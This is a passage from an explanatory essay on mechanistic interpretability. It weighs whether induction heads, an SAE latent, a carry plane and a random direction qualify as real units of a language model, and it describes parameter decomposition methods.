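| Role and content | Predict which later parts will change, and examine inputs on which the model makes mistakes | A rival label that fits the ordinary cases | The rival label predicts better |
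| Boundaries | Predict the results of new experiments from this way of dividing the network | A rotated, coarser or finer division | The other division predicts as well with no more detail |

The last two rows aren't in Craver's list. The row on role and content comes from Harding and from Hu and colleagues, and the row on boundaries responds to Franklin-Hall's quarter-neurons.

### Induction heads

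The induction head is a good first candidate because researchers have studied it for years and know exactly what it is supposed to do. It finds an earlier copy of the current token, the word or word fragment the model is processing, and predicts that whatever followed that copy will come next.

Suppose a model has read "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". The algorithm needs two attention heads in different layers.

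1. The earlier head copies information from each token to the one after it. The position of "sat" now also holds the information that the previous word was "cat".
2. At the second "cat", the later head searches for a position that holds this information, and finds "sat".
3. The later head copies "sat" forward and makes the model more likely to say it next.

The later head is the induction head. It works even if the phrase never appeared in training, because the rule applies to any pair of tokens.

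*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a test for induction heads in which a model is given a sequence of random tokens followed by the same sequence again. Because the tokens are random, the model cannot rely on anything it has memorised about language. A head counts as an induction head if it attends to the token that followed the current one the first time and also makes that token more likely. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that in earlier work they had used the term more loosely, for a cluster of behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together.

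Their larger hypothesis was that induction heads might produce most *in-context learning*, a model's ability to use what it has read in the prompt without any change to its weights. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" covers 34 models studied during training and more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. Early in training, induction heads suddenly formed in models with more than one layer, and in-context learning improved sharply at the same time. Changing the architecture so that induction heads formed at a different time shifted the improvement with them. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning. Some of the same heads also matched similar but not identical patterns, which made it more plausible that they did more than copy.

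Olsson and colleagues rated their evidence for the hypothesis that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal in small attention-only models, but only medium and correlational in large models. Much of their argument for large models was that their behaviour seemed continuous with that of small ones.

### How much do induction heads contribute?

"In-context learning" also commonly means learning a task from a few examples in the prompt, such as ten words with their opposites, followed by an eleventh word to complete. In 2023 and 2024, other researchers found that some heads carry a compact code for the task, called a *function vector*. Adding this code to the model's activations often lets the model do the task without useful examples.

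Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared these function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models ranging from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on correct prompts and measured how much more likely the right answer became.

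The top 2% of induction heads and the top 2% of function-vector heads hardly overlapped, and in seven models they didn't overlap at all. But function-vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90% to 95% of all heads, so removing many induction heads will also remove some function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt therefore protected the top 2% of one type while they removed heads of the other. They replaced each removed head's output with its average and tested the models on 19 tasks.

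| What they measured | Removing induction heads | Removing function-vector heads |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on tasks learned from examples | In models above a billion parameters, about the same effect as removing random heads | A large fall |
| Advantage in predicting the 500th token over the 50th | The larger effect in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap narrows with size | The smaller effect |

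Whether induction heads pass the relevance test depends on which behaviour "in-context learning" refers to. Earlier studies, including one by Bansal and colleagues on a model with 66 billion parameters, reported that removing induction heads damaged learning from examples, but they didn't control for the overlap between the two kinds of head. In Yin and Steinhardt's smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally, which may be one reason people drew the wrong conclusions about larger models from results in small ones.

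Removing induction heads has a weak effect, but they may still contribute to learning from examples, since other heads may compensate for their loss. Sparing the function-vector heads when removing induction heads also spares any head that does both jobs. Yin and Steinhardt found many heads that started as induction heads and later became function-vector heads, and none that changed in the other direction. They suggest that induction may be a stepping stone to the more complex mechanism. Alternatively, these heads may keep doing both jobs, with their induction scores falling as their attention spreads. This second explanation is hard to reconcile with the finding that removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still does a lot of damage.

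The effect of removing a unit can also depend on how the model was built. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) trained three 36-layer models on the same 100 billion tokens. One was an ordinary model, another started with four layers and grew by copying layers during training, and the third ran one block of eight layers twice. In all three, removing function-vector heads hurt learning from examples more than removing induction heads did. But removing larger numbers of induction heads harmed the grown and looped models more than the ordinary one, both in learning from examples and in their advantage on later tokens.

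These models also make it unclear how to count units. The twelve strongest induction heads in the grown model descended from four heads in its original four layers, and ten of them came from just two of those four. Each copy then trained separately. In the looped model, one head with one set of weights runs at two depths, and Kapl and colleagues counted and removed each use separately. That head is one unit if a unit is a set of weights, but two if a unit is a step in the computation.

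An induction head may also be too small a unit, because its algorithm requires an earlier head to pass on information about the previous token. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes *context matching* heads, which help induction heads learn the hidden rules behind a sequence. Removing them made the induction heads learn less from the context. Removing the same number of other heads at random did much less damage to the model's predictions. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) uses a stricter version of this control for induction heads. It matches the number of randomly removed heads in each layer, because a layer's position might explain part of the damage.

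### A latent, a plane and a random direction

The second candidate is latent 6510 in Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues' detector of words that start with S. It fails the stability test because of feature absorption. The probe that detected the S in "short" is evidence for the direction, but not for the latent's pattern of activity.

Nobody seems to have reported whether latent 6510 reappears when the autoencoder is trained from another seed, but its label is a reason to check. Gerasimov and colleagues compared automatic descriptions of latents in GPT-2 and found the word "substring" in 39% of the descriptions of latents that rarely recurred across runs and 11% of those of latents that nearly always did. GPT-5 distinguished the two groups with an accuracy of 0.88 using only the descriptions. Gerasimov and colleagues also built new autoencoders from the latents that recurred most often across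 many runs. After a little more training, the new autoencoders reconstructed the activations about as well as ordinary ones. A researcher who can train several autoencoders should therefore probably choose candidates from the latents that recur most often, though this won't remove faults common to every run, such as absorption.

A candidate unit can be a low-dimensional subspace, such as the plane in Llama 3.1 8B that Sutter, Yao and colleagues matched to carrying the one in addition. The plane passes the intervention test, but removing it hardly affected the model's sums, so there is little evidence that the model uses it to add.

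It would help to know whether another method, or a search from another starting point, finds the same plane. The control for such a comparison is the overlap expected by chance. If a space has $D$ dimensions, a random direction in it has on average

$$\frac{r}{D}$$

of its squared length inside any given subspace of $r$ dimensions. Llama's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so the chance overlap with a plane is about 0.05%, and even a modest overlap between two searches would be informative. For the large subspaces that Gerasimov and colleagues found in GPT-2, it is more than half, and a high overlap would mean much less.

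A random direction, the fourth candidate, shows how easy some of the criteria are to pass. Anyone can read its value and set it. It also passes both halves of Craver's relevance test if any change is enough, because its value varies with almost every input and patching it nearly always changes the output slightly. To exclude it, we have to look at the size of the effect. If we average Tanyel and Ayvaz's approximation for copying one direction over all random unit directions $d$, we get

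$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)\big] = \frac{w \cdot \Delta}{D}.$$

Here $w \cdot \Delta$ is again the effect of copying the whole activation. In Gemma-2-2B, where $D$ is 2,304, a random direction has on average about 0.04% of that effect. A direction chosen in advance that has 5% of the effect does far better than chance. If the researcher searched for the direction, she should compare it with the best random direction from an equally long search, which will have a larger effect than the average one.

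The table below gives a judgement for each candidate, based on the studies in its last row. "Missing" means that none of those studies reports a result for that candidate.

| | Induction heads | Latent 6510 | Carry plane | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | The role passes, but individual heads often change | Fails on "short" | Missing | Can appear to pass, since latents with random directions get fairly accurate descriptions |
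| Robust detectability | Passes in small models, where the weights support the behavioural test, but in large ones the evidence is mainly behavioural | Partial, since a probe finds the direction but also finds cases the latent misses | Missing | Fails, since another search won't return it |
| Intervenability | Passes for predicting later tokens | Missing for ordinary S words | Passes | Fails, unless the push is very large |
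| Plausibility | Passes, since removal affects ordinary text | Passes, since ordinary words activate it | Missing | Passes, since every input gives it a value |
| Relevance | Passes for later tokens, weak for learning from examples above a billion parameters | Fails on "short", where another latent does the work | Doubtful, since removal barely matters | Fails on the size of the effect |
| Judged from | Olsson and colleagues, Yin and Steinhardt, Kapl and colleagues, Tigges and colleagues | Chanin and colleagues | Sutter, Yao and colleagues | Korznikov and colleagues, and the calculation above |

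### What can one claim after mixed results?

No candidate passes every test, but the results do support the claim that many language models contain heads that find and continue repeated patterns, and that these heads help models predict later tokens in ordinary text. The results don't establish that these heads are *the* mechanism of in-context learning. Evidence that controls for their overlap with function-vector heads is missing for models much larger than 7 billion parameters, such as today's leading ones.

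Someone could use latent 6510 to search a large collection of text for words that start with S, since missing a few does little harm in such a search. But calling it the model's representation of the first letter would be a mistake, and a word that doesn't activate it may still start with S.

An experimenter can make the model drop a carry by patching the carry plane, which supports the claim that the plane can be used to control the model. That may be all she wants. To claim that the model normally uses the plane to add, she would need to show that removing it causes the predicted mistakes, or find the part that takes over when it is gone.

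A failed test can also help a researcher choose which claim to test next. Induction heads fail as a general explanation of learning from examples but pass tests for a narrower behaviour, so the researcher should keep the unit and narrow the behaviour. For latent 6510, the behaviour is clear but the unit's boundary is wrong, so she should test the direction that the probe found instead.

### Looking for units in the weights

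Three of these candidates are directions or planes in a network's activations, and the fourth is a part that engineers built into the network. *Parameter decomposition* is a method for finding units in the weights instead. The goal is to write a network's weights as a sum of simple components, only a few of which matter for any one input.

Suppose a layer multiplies its input by the matrix $W$, and the inputs are nearly always (1, 0) or (0, 1). We could divide the matrix in either of these ways:

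$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For the input (1, 0), the layer's output is (1, 0). In the first division, the first component produces this alone, so we can delete the second without changing the output. In the second division, the components produce (1, 1) and (0, −1), so we need both. The method selects the first division because it uses one component per input. If the inputs were usually (1, 1) and (1, −1), it would select the second. The choice depends on the data, as it does for a sparse autoencoder.

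In early 2025, Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues introduced a method that splits a network's weights into components. The components must add up to the original weights and be as simple as possible, and the network must need only a few of them for each input. In toy networks, the method recovered mechanisms the researchers already knew, including some that were spread over more than one layer. But it needed a lot of computing power and was sensitive to its settings.

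Later that year, Bushnaq, Braun and Lee Sharkey published a version called *stochastic parameter decomposition*, which was less sensitive and worked on slightly larger networks. It estimates each component's importance for each input, then shrinks the unimportant components by random amounts. Training penalises any resulting change in the network's output. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* applies the approach to language models, where there is no known list of true mechanisms to check the results against.

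Parameter decomposition has an advantage over sparse autoencoders because its components are supposed to add up to the whole network, whereas their latents leave part of the activation unexplained. It could also help with attention heads that seem to serve two functions. If a head does both induction and function-vector work, the method might split its weights into two components, each active on different prompts.

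However, the method's success on ablation tests is weaker evidence than it seems. The method trains the components so that the network works without those rated unimportant, so a later test that removes the same components on similar text partly repeats the training. Researchers could test the method better by removing components on new kinds of input, training the decomposition again from another seed, and applying the method to a network with random weights. If a component of a language model passed these tests, researchers would still need to predict its role before running an experiment to check it.
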